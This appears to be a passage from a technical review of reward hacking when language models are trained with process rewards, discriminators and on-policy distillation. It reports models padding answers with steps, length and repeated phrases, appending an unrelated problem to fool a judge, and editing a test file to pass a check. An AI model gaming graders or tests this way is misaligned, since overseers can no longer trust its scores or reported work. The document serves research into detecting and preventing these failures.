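A language model usually solves a mathematics problem in steps, and a training program can score each step, much as RoboStep scores the stages of a robot's task. The scorer, called a process reward model, takes the problem and the solution so far and outputs a number, often between 0 and 1.

Most process reward models score whether a step is valid, not whether it resembles a demonstrator's. But they make the effect of adding up step scores easier to see, because the scorer usually stays fixed during training, unlike a discriminator that keeps changing. Even if the scorer scores every step correctly, the language model may still gain reward by writing more steps.

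### Repeating easy steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave the first clear account of this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with a reward of 5 for a correct final answer plus the score of every step. Six extra steps with scores of 0.9 add 5.4, which is more than the 5 for a correct answer. The rewards are also not discounted, so delay does not reduce them, unlike in the three-state task.

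In one example, the trained model had to find the tenth term of a sequence. It began with generic steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98. It ended with single words and an emoji, which still scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The total score was 146.42.

The scorer's training helps to explain these scores. For each step in the training data, another model tried eight times to complete the solution from there, and the step counted as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. A step that adds nothing leaves the answer as reachable as before, so it counts as correct too. The score therefore measures how good a position the solution has reached, like a potential in shaping theory. Adding up the scores rewards the model again at every step for staying in a good position.

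### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues tried two corrections. Write r_k for the score of step k in a solution with K steps. Clip subtracts a threshold η and removes anything above zero:

min(r_k − η, 0).

A good step then earns nothing and a poor one costs something. Delta instead gives each step the difference between its score and the next one's, r_k − r_{k+1}. The last step but one keeps its own score, and the last gets zero because the reward for a correct answer already covers it. For four steps, the total telescopes:

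(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + r₃ + 0 = r₁.

Suppose the four scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and the model then repeats the second step twice:

| Reward | Original solution | With two repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| Clip, η = 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Both corrections make the repeats worthless, and in training both prevented the collapse in accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems:

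| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.90% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% |
| Correct answer + sum of scores | 11.16% |
| Correct answer + Clip | 30.30% |
| Correct answer + Delta | 30.68% |
| Correct answer + Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

The figure for summed scores comes from the first pass through the training data, because the model got much worse later.

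Delta can still reward extra steps, though its total doesn't show this. The training algorithm credits each step with the rewards from that step onward. Under Delta, these add up to r_k plus the reward for the answer, or to the reward for the answer alone if the step is the last. So wherever the model could finish, adding another step can still earn up to 1 more than finishing. Clipping the scores first removes this incentive, since no clipped score is above zero. This may be why the combination did best, but its advantage is small. Across six models, it changed MATH accuracy by between −0.42 and +0.86 points compared with rewarding only correct answers.

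Simpler remedies did not reliably work. Gao and colleagues padded a correct solution by repeating its last sentence. With enough repeats, the padded version scored higher than the original, whether they penalized length or divided the score by the number of steps. Dividing gives the average score per step, which rises whenever the model repeats an above-average step.

### Thinking without solving

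Summing scores can also lead a model to leave out the hard part of a solution. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer on solutions in which people had marked each step as right or wrong, then used its scores to train Qwen2.5 models. When they summed the scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%. The model had learned to write thinking steps, which restate the problem and plan an approach, instead of a solution.

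In one of their examples, a response has three thinking steps, scoring 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, followed by six solution steps, scoring 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. The total reward is 2.54, but it would have been 2.71 for the thinking steps alone. When each step gets credit for all the rewards from that point on, the thinking steps receive 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while every solution step receives a negative number. Even the first solution step, which scored 0.90, receives −0.17 because of the mistakes after it. The update therefore makes the thinking steps more likely and the solution steps less likely.

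Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. If step w has the lowest score in a response of n steps, the credit for step t is

min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w.

In the example, the first seven steps each get −0.70 and the last two get nothing. In practice, the program multiplies each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores, then adds up the results as before. Adding good steps can't raise the minimum score, so padding a response with them doesn't increase its reward.

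But each further step is another chance of a low score, so the minimum favours short responses. In the example, the thinking steps alone have a minimum of 0.75, which still beats the failed solution's −0.70. Training with the minimum and no correct answers went well until step 270, when the model began to produce irrelevant phrases such as "Thank you" or nothing at all. The same thing happened in all of Cheng and colleagues' experiments that used process rewards alone. They blame the scorer's design, since it reads from left to right and has to score a harmless phrase before it's clear that no solution will follow.

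Adding a reward for correct answers on 800 of the 8,000 training problems kept training stable. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this mixture averaged 53.3% on the five benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for process rewards alone and 48.3% for correct answers alone. Almost all of that lead comes from AMC23, where the mixture scored 82.5% and the other two each scored 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the mixture's average is within 0.7 points of each of the others. The figures come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't show the later collapse under process rewards alone.

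The mixture could still lead to repetition. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards, the model began to write long, repetitive responses. These still contained the right answer, so they received the full reward for it. Training collapsed within five updates. Withholding that reward from repetitive responses did not help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the repetition detector missed.

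### Splitting and merging steps

Using an average instead of a sum doesn't stop a model from exploiting the number of steps, because the model decides where one step ends and the next begins. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a language model to judge each step of a solution and then the solution as a whole. In one experiment, the reward was

0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · y,

where k of the n steps are correct and y is 1 if the whole solution passes and 0 if it fails.

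Suppose four of the eight steps in a solution are correct. If the model splits those four into twelve, the share of correct steps rises from 0.5 to 0.75 although the mathematics hasn't changed. Models did learn to split steps. One problem took 19 steps early in training and 39 later, with simple additions spread over several steps.

Another reward led models to do the opposite and put the whole solution into a single step. It gave each step +1 or −1, divided by the number of steps, and compared the result with the average for a step across all attempts at the problem.

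Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the division, which gives one step the full reward of 1 and many steps a small fraction each. But for a fully correct solution, the fractions also add up to 1. The cause seems to be that the program subtracts the average once per step. If the average is 0.1, a single step keeps 0.9 after the subtraction, while eight steps worth 0.125 each keep only 0.2 in total. Cheng and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they subtracted an average for each step, and stopped it by spreading the subtraction over tokens.

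The judge's verdict on the whole solution, without any step count, worked well as a reward. Models trained on it averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for models trained on whether their answers were correct. Even this reward needed strict rules about format. Without them, models ended their responses with an unrelated problem that they could solve. The judge assessed that problem instead and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real problems fell to almost zero.

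### Crediting each part of a reference once

A program can also score an agent's steps by comparing them with a reference, which is much closer to imitation. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (SCPO) to train language models that act over many turns. The reference is one of the agent's own successful attempts, so the agent in effect provides its own demonstration.

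SCPO addresses a weakness of training on success alone, which penalises even the good steps of a failed attempt. The agent makes eight attempts at each task. If any succeed, SCPO uses the longest successful one as the reference. A fixed text-comparison model then scores, from 0 to 1, how similar each step of a failed attempt is to each step of the reference.

Rewarding this similarity directly would invite the kind of stalling seen in Dejavu. SCPO therefore gives credit only when a step meets two conditions:

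- Its similarity to a reference step is at least 0.6.
- That reference step lies beyond every one that the attempt has already earned credit for.

The credit is (M − 0.4)/0.6, where M is the similarity, so a match of 0.7 earns 0.5. Each reference step can give credit only once, so a 20-step reference gives at most 20 credits, however long the failed attempt is. Under this rule, the gripper that swung back and forth would earn reward only for getting further than before.

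The rule moves only forward through the reference, but it need not take the failed attempt's steps in the order they happened. By default, the program processes them in order of text length, which the training software already uses to balance its workload. An agent can therefore earn credit for doing the right things in the wrong order. Processing the steps in the order they happened lowered the success rate from 93.7% to 90.4% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. Xu and colleagues explain that early steps are mostly routine navigation, which uses up the available credit when processed first.

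The table compares SCPO with GiGPO, the method it builds on. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and model size is the number of parameters.

| Method | Model size | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 1.5 billion | 86.7% | 65.0% |
| SCPO | 1.5 billion | 93.7% | 74.8% |
| GiGPO | 7 billion | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| SCPO | 7 billion | 95.3% | 77.5% |

When the smaller model could earn credit repeatedly for the same reference step, its success rate on ALFWorld fell 3.6 points to 90.1%. That drop is smaller than the standard deviation of SCPO's own results over three runs, which was 4.1 points. It also doesn't show how often agents would loop without the rule, because success rate doesn't count repeated actions.

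The method brought no clear improvement in early experiments on mathematics and code. Xu and colleagues suggest that the comparison model could not reliably distinguish a correct step from a subtly wrong one.

### Gathering evidence without committing

Stalling can occur even when the program doesn't add up scores over later turns. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. The model can inspect footage and use editing tools for up to 100 turns, but it scores nothing unless it saves a finished result.

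A second language model scored each turn +1 for new evidence or real progress, 0 for routine work and −1 for errors. The program compared each turn's score with the scores of other attempts at the same turn number and added the result, at a weight of 0.5, to the credit for the final outcome. An average extra turn therefore added no credit, whereas an extra step always adds credit when positive scores are summed.

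The agent still learned to put off finishing:

| Training | Turns | Tool calls | Cut off before finishing | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 45.1 | 52.2 | 0.3% | 0.413 |
| Outcome + turn scores | 82.4 | 165.8 | 44.1% | 0.334 |
| Outcome + turn scores, phased out | 56.9 | 99.5 | 6.2% | 0.447 |

Late in training, the agent kept calling tools to gather evidence but often ran out of budget before committing to a result. The judge's scores continued to rise while the outcome scores fell.

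Zhao and colleagues suggest that the turn scores encouraged useful habits, such as looking at the footage, which the agent then overused. The judge's instructions make this plausible, because on any turn an agent that finds new evidence can score +1, while one that only saves its answer may score 0. The instructions penalise repetition only if the agent runs exactly the same command and gets the same output three turns in a row, so an agent can avoid the penalty by changing the command slightly.

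In the third row, the weight of the turn scores fell to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50. This kept much of the extra inspection and improved the score most on the longest task, which was adding sound and transitions. The score there was 0.293, compared with 0.201 for outcomes alone. Each row is a single training run, so the smaller differences are uncertain, but the rise in unfinished attempts from 0.3% to 44.1% is too large to dismiss.

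### Paying coding agents for changes in progress

In programming, a training program can measure progress by running tests, without asking a judge. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, use this to reward agents that fix bugs in large software projects. The program calculates a potential Φ after each action from two measures:

- **Navigation** is the average exposure of the relevant files. A file counts 0.2 once its name appears in a search and 1 once the agent has read it, and this value never falls.
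- **Verification** is the share of failing tests that the agent has fixed, minus a penalty if tests that used to pass now fail.

Navigation has a weight of 0.05 and verification 0.2. The reward for an action is the change in potential, Φ_t − Φ_{t−1}, so reading the same file again earns nothing. Over a whole episode, the changes telescope and total at most 0.25, regardless of the number of actions.

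Each action also gets a small share of later rewards, so a useful search gets some credit for the fix that follows. This doesn't make it worthwhile to break something and then repair it, because an action that lowers the potential by x still receives −0.82x if the next action restores it.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, agents trained this way solved 63.8% of tasks and averaged 81.8 turns. GRPO, a standard method that uses only the final outcome, reached 58.2% in 113.5 turns. Removing only the rewards for progress from Cui and colleagues' method lowered success to 59.4% and raised the average to 115.5 turns. The untrained model averaged 79.6 turns, so training on outcomes alone lengthened episodes.

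For a second kind of task, writing a whole project from scratch, Cui and colleagues count passing tests and cap the change from a single action at a gain of 3 or a loss of 6. Like Dejavu's cap, this allows a loop that gains reward. An agent that breaks 30 tests at once loses only 6, and if it then repairs them three at a time, it gains 30. With their weight of 0.1, the net gain is 2.4, while the credit for the final outcome never exceeds 1. There is no sign that agents found this loop. On NL2Repo-Bench, a benchmark for such tasks, their agents took 90.2 turns on average, compared with 124.3 for agents trained with GRPO.

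## Discriminators that tell a model's answers from the demonstrator's

Some recent methods train language models much as GAIL trains simulated robots, with a discriminator that learns to tell the model's output from a demonstrator's. The main difference is that this discriminator gives a finished answer a single score instead of rewarding each step, so a model can't raise its total reward just by taking more steps. In one experiment, answers still grew to almost three times the demonstrator's average length, because the discriminator had learned to treat longer answers as more likely to be the demonstrator's.

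### Learning from a teacher's text

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft Research, introduced Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD). Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" (here, the demonstrator). The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and OpenAI gives outsiders the model's text but not its internal probabilities. The usual method then is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers, which is behavioural cloning for text.

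GAD adds a discriminator, which starts as a copy of the student with an extra output that gives each answer a score s. This score can be any number, unlike the probability D. For each prompt, the discriminator compares an answer from the teacher with one from the student, and training lowers the loss

−log σ(s_teacher − s_student),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference into a probability. If the teacher's answer scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. If the two scores are equal, it is 0.69, and if the student's answer scores 2 points higher, it is 2.13.

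The student writes eight answers to each prompt, and the discriminator's score for each answer is the student's reward. GRPO then raises the probability of the answers that scored above the group's average. The discriminator trains on the same eight answers, each paired with the teacher's answer, and the cycle repeats.

Before adversarial training starts, both networks warm up for one pass through the data. The student is fine-tuned on the teacher's answers while the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from the student's. With a seven-billion-parameter student, GAD scored 50.8 on a test graded by GPT-4o, compared with 49.2 for fine-tuning alone. Skipping the student's warm-up lowered GAD's score to 49.7, and skipping the discriminator's lowered it to 49.0. Ye and colleagues explain that without the student's warm-up, the discriminator can too easily recognise the student's answers,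 and that a discriminator without its own warm-up gives uninformative feedback.

The pairwise loss also helped. A three-billion-parameter student scored 48.9 with it and 47.9 with a discriminator that classified each answer separately. The largest student, with 14 billion parameters, scored 52.1, slightly above the teacher's 51.7.

### Why a single score removes the incentive to loop

If the discriminator can't distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's and gives them all the same score, every answer gets zero credit, however long it is, because GRPO subtracts the average score for the prompt. Adding 5 to every score wouldn't change this. But in the corridor, a constant reward per step made endless pacing the best policy.

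Length can therefore increase the reward only if the discriminator has learned to associate it with the teacher. This is easy to learn if the teacher tends to write a little more than the student. Padding its answers may then be much easier for the student than making them as good as GPT-5-Chat's.

In the three-state task, looping still increased the total reward even though the discriminator correctly gave the step back the lowest possible score. When each answer gets a single score, padding stops increasing the reward as soon as the discriminator stops giving padded answers higher scores. Retraining the discriminator should therefore help more in this setting.

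### Frozen and retrained discriminators

Ye and colleagues tested this by comparing GAD with training against a frozen discriminator. For the frozen version, they fine-tuned a student for one pass through the data, then held it fixed while they trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes. Finally, they froze the discriminator and trained the student against it.

After about 300 steps, the student began to exploit the reward, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. The limit was 1,536 tokens, and the teacher's answers averaged 329 on the test prompts. When the discriminator kept training, Ye and colleagues saw no such exploitation over about 2,400 steps, including the warm-up.

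With an ideal discriminator, AIRL's reward for a step is a log-ratio. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives a reward of the same form for a whole answer y to a prompt x, which helps to explain the difference:

log[τ(y|x)/q(y|x)] + c(x).

Here τ is the probability that the teacher gives that answer, and q is that answer's probability among the student answers the discriminator trained on. The term c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it drops out when GRPO subtracts the average.

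For example, suppose answers differ only in being long or short, and the teacher writes long ones 60% of the time. The rewards depend on what the student was doing when the discriminator last trained:

| Student's share of long answers | Reward for a long answer | Reward for a short answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.69 | −0.56 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | −0.41 | 1.39 |

A discriminator frozen as it is in the first row always scores long answers higher, so the student earns the most reward by writing only long answers, even though 40% of the teacher's are short. Retraining the discriminator removes this bias once the student, like the teacher, writes long answers 60% of the time, and reverses it if the student writes them more often.

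Freezing the discriminator can also reward answers longer than any the teacher wrote. Suppose the lengths of both models' answers follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 150 tokens, and the averages are 329 for the teacher and 320 for the student. These are roughly the averages for the teacher and a fine-tuned student on the test prompts. The log-ratio then rises linearly with length, from 0.002 at 329 tokens to 0.39 at 1,300. Neither model would write 1,300 tokens, but the ideal frozen discriminator would still score an answer of that length higher than a typical answer from the teacher.

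### Answers that remained longer than the teacher's

GAD's stability claim needs some qualification. For each experiment, Ye and colleagues reported the saved version of the model with the highest GPT-4o score among those "whose response length is within an acceptable range". Readers therefore can't tell from the reported models how often length went outside that range during training.

Even these models wrote more than the teacher. The table gives average lengths in tokens for the 14-billion-parameter student on four sets of test prompts:

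| Model | LMSYS-Chat | Dolly | SelfInst | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 329 | 149 | 189 | 379 |
| Student before training | 322 | 202 | 252 | 475 |
| Fine-tuned student | 319 | 151 | 200 | 403 |
| GAD student | 439 | 263 | 284 | 500 |

Ye and colleagues write that GAD preserves the original student's distribution of answer lengths. This is roughly true on Vicuna, but on LMSYS-Chat, which also supplied the training prompts, answers became about a third longer. All five students they trained with GAD wrote longer answers than the teacher on all four sets.

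The extra length may also have raised the scores, since GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail. Human raters also chose GAD more than half the time in nearly all comparisons, but they too may have liked longer answers.

*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) reports "strong length inflation" in standard adversarial distillation, and output lengths much closer to the teacher's with its own method than with GAD. The paper promotes a rival method, but its criticism agrees with GAD's own figures. Retraining seems to have prevented runaway growth without making the student match the teacher's length.

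### Inspecting the cue in PARED

GAD's discriminator is a large neural network, so it's hard to tell which cues it uses. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, built one whose weights a person can read. Their method, PARED, describes each answer by eight numbers:

- a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from another language model
- the proportions of five topics, which a statistical model finds in the text
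- the answer's length in tokens, divided by 2,048.

The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. The reward is log D, and training also penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. The demonstrations were 4,000 answers by GPT-5.1, half written for adults and half for children. Each audience had a separate discriminator. The policy was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, either as released or after fine-tuning on the demonstrations.

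Wiliński and colleagues first checked what a frozen discriminator would learn from length and the five topics alone. For adults, the largest weights were 3.41 on length multiplied by one topic, 2.83 on length and 2.42 on length squared. For children, the two largest were 3.45 on length multiplied by a topic and 3.26 on length. On answers outside the training data, length correlated with score at 0.94 for adults and 0.92 for children. A model trained against this discriminator could evidently raise its reward by writing more, but they did not train one for this check.

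In a separate experiment, they trained the fine-tuned model against discriminators with all eight features. The frozen discriminators again had positive weights on length (2.57 for adults and 3.75 for children), along with several interactions. If both quality scores are 9 out of 10 and interactions with topics are ignored, lengthening an answer from 574 to 1,480 tokens multiplies the discriminators' estimated odds that it came from the demonstrator by about 15 for adults and 7 for children.

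This is almost exactly what happened in training. The table compares the frozen discriminators with ones refitted on each new batch of answers. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen demonstration scores higher than a randomly chosen answer from the policy, so a discriminator with an AUC of 0.5 does no better than chance.

| Measure | Frozen | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, first 50 steps | 574 | 553 |
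| Average length, last 50 steps | 1,480 | 648 |
| AUC, adults | 0.094 | 0.546 |
| AUC, children | 0.057 | 0.533 |
| Win rate against the released model | 58.1% | 85.8% |

By the end, the policy's answers were nearly three times as long as the demonstrations, which averaged 532 tokens, yet the frozen discriminators ranked the answers above the demonstrations more than 90% of the time. An AUC this far below 0.5 is a warning sign, because a policy that only imitated well would bring it close to 0.5.

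Log D is negative, so an agent that receives it at every step is encouraged to end the episode early. Here the same formula made answers longer. Each answer received only one score, so the sign of the reward did not encourage shorter answers, and the learned weight on length determined whether answers grew or shrank.

### How much the PARED comparison proves

A judge model chose the retrained version's answers over the frozen version's in 84.2% of direct comparisons, excluding ties. The fine-tuned model that both versions started from won 79.0% of its comparisons with the released model, so training against the frozen discriminators apparently made the model worse.

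The failure depended on the starting point. When training began from the released model instead, the frozen discriminators caused no large growth in length, and the retrained version won only 53.4% of direct comparisons, too close to half to be conclusive. One possible reason for the difference is that the fine-tuned model already resembled the demonstrations. The discriminators' initial AUC was 0.522 for the fine-tuned model and 0.831 for the released model, so with the fine-tuned model they had few real differences to learn from and may have relied on accidental ones.

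Removing length from the features worked almost as well as retraining the discriminators. With length removed, the policy that started from the fine-tuned model won 83.7% of comparisons with the released model under frozen discriminators and 84.6% under retrained ones, so the gap between the two nearly disappeared. The judge assessed these answers in a separate batch, which means the results aren't strictly comparable with those in the table.

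Wiliński and colleagues limit their claim to the failure they observed and don't claim that retraining prevents other ways of exploiting a reward. They base the claim on lengths and AUC and treat win rates as a separate measure of quality. A single judge model decided the winners, and they acknowledge it may have favoured certain styles or lengths. Their confidence intervals don't cover variation between training runs.

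With retraining, too, the policy's answers started close to the demonstrations in length but ended about 22% longer, while the AUC stayed near 0.5. The policy also moved further from the demonstrations on a measure that compares all eight features at once. Two sets of answers can therefore differ even when a discriminator can't tell them apart.

### When retraining makes length oscillate

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, found a different problem with retraining. Their method, VARL, combines a discriminator with a check on whether the answer is correct. The reward is the discriminator's score, D, if the answer passes the check and zero if it fails. For stories, a language model instead judges whether the policy's story is better than a person's.

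When the discriminator read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length. Because it kept training, story length swung widely rather than growing without limit. The two-length example suggests why. If the student writes too many long stories, the retrained discriminator starts to favour short ones, and the student may then overshoot in the other direction. Training was less stable, and the stories won fewer comparisons.

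Damani and colleagues got steadier results by giving the discriminator a short description of each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality instead of the story itself. This removes length as a direct cue, much as dropping it from PARED's features does. It also stops the discriminator from directly penalizing stories of the wrong length, although the description of style mentions wordiness.

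Retraining was most useful in another of their experiments. The model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle, but it could also pass the check by editing the test file, as about 10% of the demonstrations did. The model trained with VARL began to cheat around step 30, then almost stopped. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator classified it as the model's behaviour and gave it a lower reward. By the end, the model cheated 1% of the time, compared with more than 96% for models that were fine-tuned and then rewarded only for passing the test.

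This depended on the demonstrations being mostly free of cheating. A discriminator that compares answers with demonstrations can discourage cheating only if the demonstrator cheats less than the model. If every demonstration had included an edited test file, the discriminator would have rewarded the model for editing it too.

### Loops across training

A policy can also exploit a discriminator by using different tricks at different stages of training. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) observed this in *Escaping the Verifier* with RARO, a method that uses only demonstrated answers to train a model to reason. RARO's discriminator, called the critic, is a language model that is given both the demonstrator's answer and the policy's. After some reasoning, it either picks one as the demonstrator's or declares a tie. The policy receives a reward of 1 if the critic picks wrongly and 0.6 for a tie.

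The critic trains on both new answers and answers from a store of everything the policy has written so far. Without the store, the critic's reward began to swing severely after about 300 steps. Cai and colleagues suggest that the policy was cycling through patterns that fooled the critic, returning to old ones once the critic could no longer detect them. Eventually the critic rated every comparison a tie, which gave the policy no training signal. On a set of mathematics problems, accuracy was 35.4% without the store and 41.3% with it.

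A RARO policy trained without a store of old answers loops over hundreds of updates, whereas the agent in the three-state task loops within an episode. Retraining the critic can cause the longer cycle, because each update may make it better at recognising the latest trick and worse at recognising earlier ones. VARL also stores old answers, and it pauses the discriminator's training when the discriminator's accuracy on the newest answers reaches 80%.

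Storing old student answers can push the student past the teacher, as the formula from *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* shows. Suppose half of the student answers given to the discriminator are old, and 30% of those are long, while the teacher writes long answers 60% of the time. The student answers then match the teacher's in length only when the current student writes long answers 90% of the time, because 30% and 90% average to 60%. As newer answers fill the store, this target moves back towards 60%.

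PARED, however, always gives its initial data half the weight, so an ideal version of its discriminator would keep a target of this kind. This probably doesn't explain why its answers ended up too long, because the initial answers were already slightly longer than the demonstrations and the effect should have made later answers shorter.

Even with its store, RARO was less stable on poetry than on mathematics. The rewards of both the policy and the critic swung up and down, although the results improved overall. Cai and colleagues say some of this instability may reflect real ambiguity, since several styles of poem can be equally good.

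Response length also grew steadily on the mathematics problems, but this isn't necessarily padding. The critic receives only the final answer, so a longer chain of reasoning raises the reward only if it leads to an answer that the critic scores higher. Training also excludes responses that exceed a length limit, so the model can't learn from their rewards.

### Where the sign matters again

VARL gives every failed answer a reward of zero, much as robot experiments give zero reward in the absorbing state. The sign of the discriminator's reward therefore matters again, even with only one score per answer.

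Damani and colleagues considered using AIRL's formula, log D − log(1 − D). A correct answer that doesn't look much like the demonstrator's, with D = 0.2, would then earn −1.39, while a wrong answer would earn 0. Under an ideal discriminator, the average reward for correct answers can't be positive, for the same reason as in AIRL, so the model could often earn more by failing the check.

The formula −log(1 − D) avoids this because it is always positive, but it has no upper limit, so a few very convincing answers could dominate an update. Damani and colleagues use D itself, which stays between 0 and 1. A correct answer then never earns less than a wrong one, however closely the wrong one imitates the demonstrator's style or length.

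## Students that repeat themselves because the teacher's score favours it

GAD trains a discriminator because OpenAI doesn't reveal GPT-5-Chat's token probabilities. When anyone can download the teacher, a training program can compute a reward from the probability the teacher gives to each token the student writes, without a discriminator. Some students trained this way end up repeating one phrase until they reach the length limit, although their teachers almost never do.

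### Scoring each token

Researchers call the method on-policy distillation, because the student learns from its own text and not the teacher's. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 blog post from an AI company, describes the standard recipe:

1. The student writes responses to a set of prompts.
2. The teacher reads each response without writing anything. For every token, the program records the probability the teacher gives it after the same prefix, which is the prompt plus everything the student had written up to that point.
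3. The program calculates a reward for each token from the two models' probabilities.
4. The update makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely.

The reward for a token y after a prefix s is

r = log π_T(y|s) − log π_S(y|s),

where π_T is the teacher's probability and π_S the student's. If the teacher gives a token 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the reward is 0.69. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student 0.5, the reward is −1.61.

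On-policy distillation is popular because it takes little compute. According to figures that Thinking Machines Lab quotes from the Qwen team, it brought a model to 74.4% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, in 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours.

The formula has the same form as AIRL's reward, f − log π(a|s), but on-policy distillation uses the teacher's log-probability as f instead of learning f as AIRL does. As with AIRL, the average reward over the student's own tokens is the negative of a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it can't be positive.

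In robotics, mostly negative rewards of this kind encouraged agents to end episodes early. They don't have that effect here because Thinking Machines Lab sets the discount factor to zero. Each token gets credit only for its own reward, so a student gains nothing by stopping early to avoid later negative rewards. The lab reports that higher discount factors did not improve performance.

A second difference is that an ideal discriminator's output depends on how often the demonstrator and the policy reach a state as well as what they do there, while the distillation reward depends only on what they do there. A token can therefore score well after a prefix that the teacher would almost never have written.

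### Why a repeated phrase scores well

Thinking Machines Lab calls this reward "unhackable", arguing that a low divergence always corresponds to desirable behaviour from the teacher's point of view. But in the lab's own worked example, a student answers a trick question wrongly, and the reward penalises the phrases that led to the error but not the wrong answer itself, which follows predictably from them. Repetition is extremely predictable text, so it may escape the penalty in the same way.

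Suppose a student has finished a problem and written "I hope it is correct". It can now write the sentence again or stop. The probabilities below are invented, but they reflect a common pattern in language models: the more copies of a sentence the context already contains, the higher the probability of another. The last column weights the two rewards by the student's own probabilities.

| Copies so far | Teacher's probability of another | Student's probability of another | Reward for another | Reward for stopping | Average reward |
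|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −1.10 | 0.25 | −0.154 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.12 | −0.69 | −0.044 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 | −0.69 | −0.004 |

After one copy, the reward favours stopping. After four, it favours another copy and penalises stopping. After 16, the models' predictions are so similar that the penalty for continuing is almost zero, while the penalty for trying to stop is still 0.69.

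In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in real models. They varied the number of copies in loops that a student had produced and found that 16 copies reduced the divergence between student and teacher 63-fold. The share of responses containing loops rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% after. One loop contained "I hope it is correct" 149 times.

They also took student responses in which at least 30% of the tokens belonged to a loop, cut each one off 200 tokens after the loop began, and had the teacher, Qwen3-8B, write the next 256 tokens. The teacher continued the loop in 93% of cases, meaning that at least 80% of the eight-token sequences it wrote already appeared at the end of the student's text. The teacher always picked its most probable token. Sampling tokens according to their probabilities would have given it more chances to leave the loop, so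 the figure might have been lower.

A teacher's probabilities don't support every loop. *Pass the Baton* (2026) gives an example in which a student has just repeated a block containing its final answer. The student assigns a probability of 79% to opening another paragraph, while the teacher assigns only 16%. Under the formula above, the token would score about −1.56, a clear penalty. But it was still among the teacher's leading candidates, and this kept the loop going in a related training method that accepts any student token on that list.

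### A sudden change within 30 steps

Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, followed the failure through training in three student–teacher pairs:

- Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B as its teacher
- Qwen2.5-Math-7B with OpenThinker3-7B
- Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B.

Luo and colleagues first gave the students supervised training on 33,000 worked solutions, then trained them by on-policy distillation on another 13,000 mathematics problems. They tracked how many responses reached the length limit, which they call the truncation rate, and how many ended in heavy repetition. They counted a response as repetitive if a standard compression program could shrink its last 10,000 characters more than tenfold.

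At first, accuracy on test problems rose and repetition stayed near zero, although about half of the smaller student's responses and 23% of the larger one's already exceeded the length limit. Then, within about 30 training steps, the truncation rate climbed to nearly 100% and the repetition rate to between 30% and 60%. On the test problems, both rates jumped at almost the same step and accuracy fell abruptly. This happened in all three pairs, with the teacher and the reward formula unchanged throughout.

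At the same time, both models began to give the student's tokens much higher probabilities. The teacher's probabilities rose more than the student's, so the average reward jumped. Repeated tokens had received higher rewards than other tokens all along, but before the collapse they were too rare to matter. Afterwards they made up about 30% of all tokens, and their average reward was 4 to 9 times that of the rest.

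Luo and colleagues explain the collapse as a feedback loop. How much a group of tokens influences an update depends on how often the student writes them and how large their rewards are. If repeated tokens count 4 to 9 times as much as others, they account for 4% to 8% of the update when they make up 1% of the text, and 63% to 79% when they make up 30%. Each update encourages more repetition, which gives repeated tokens a larger share of the next update.

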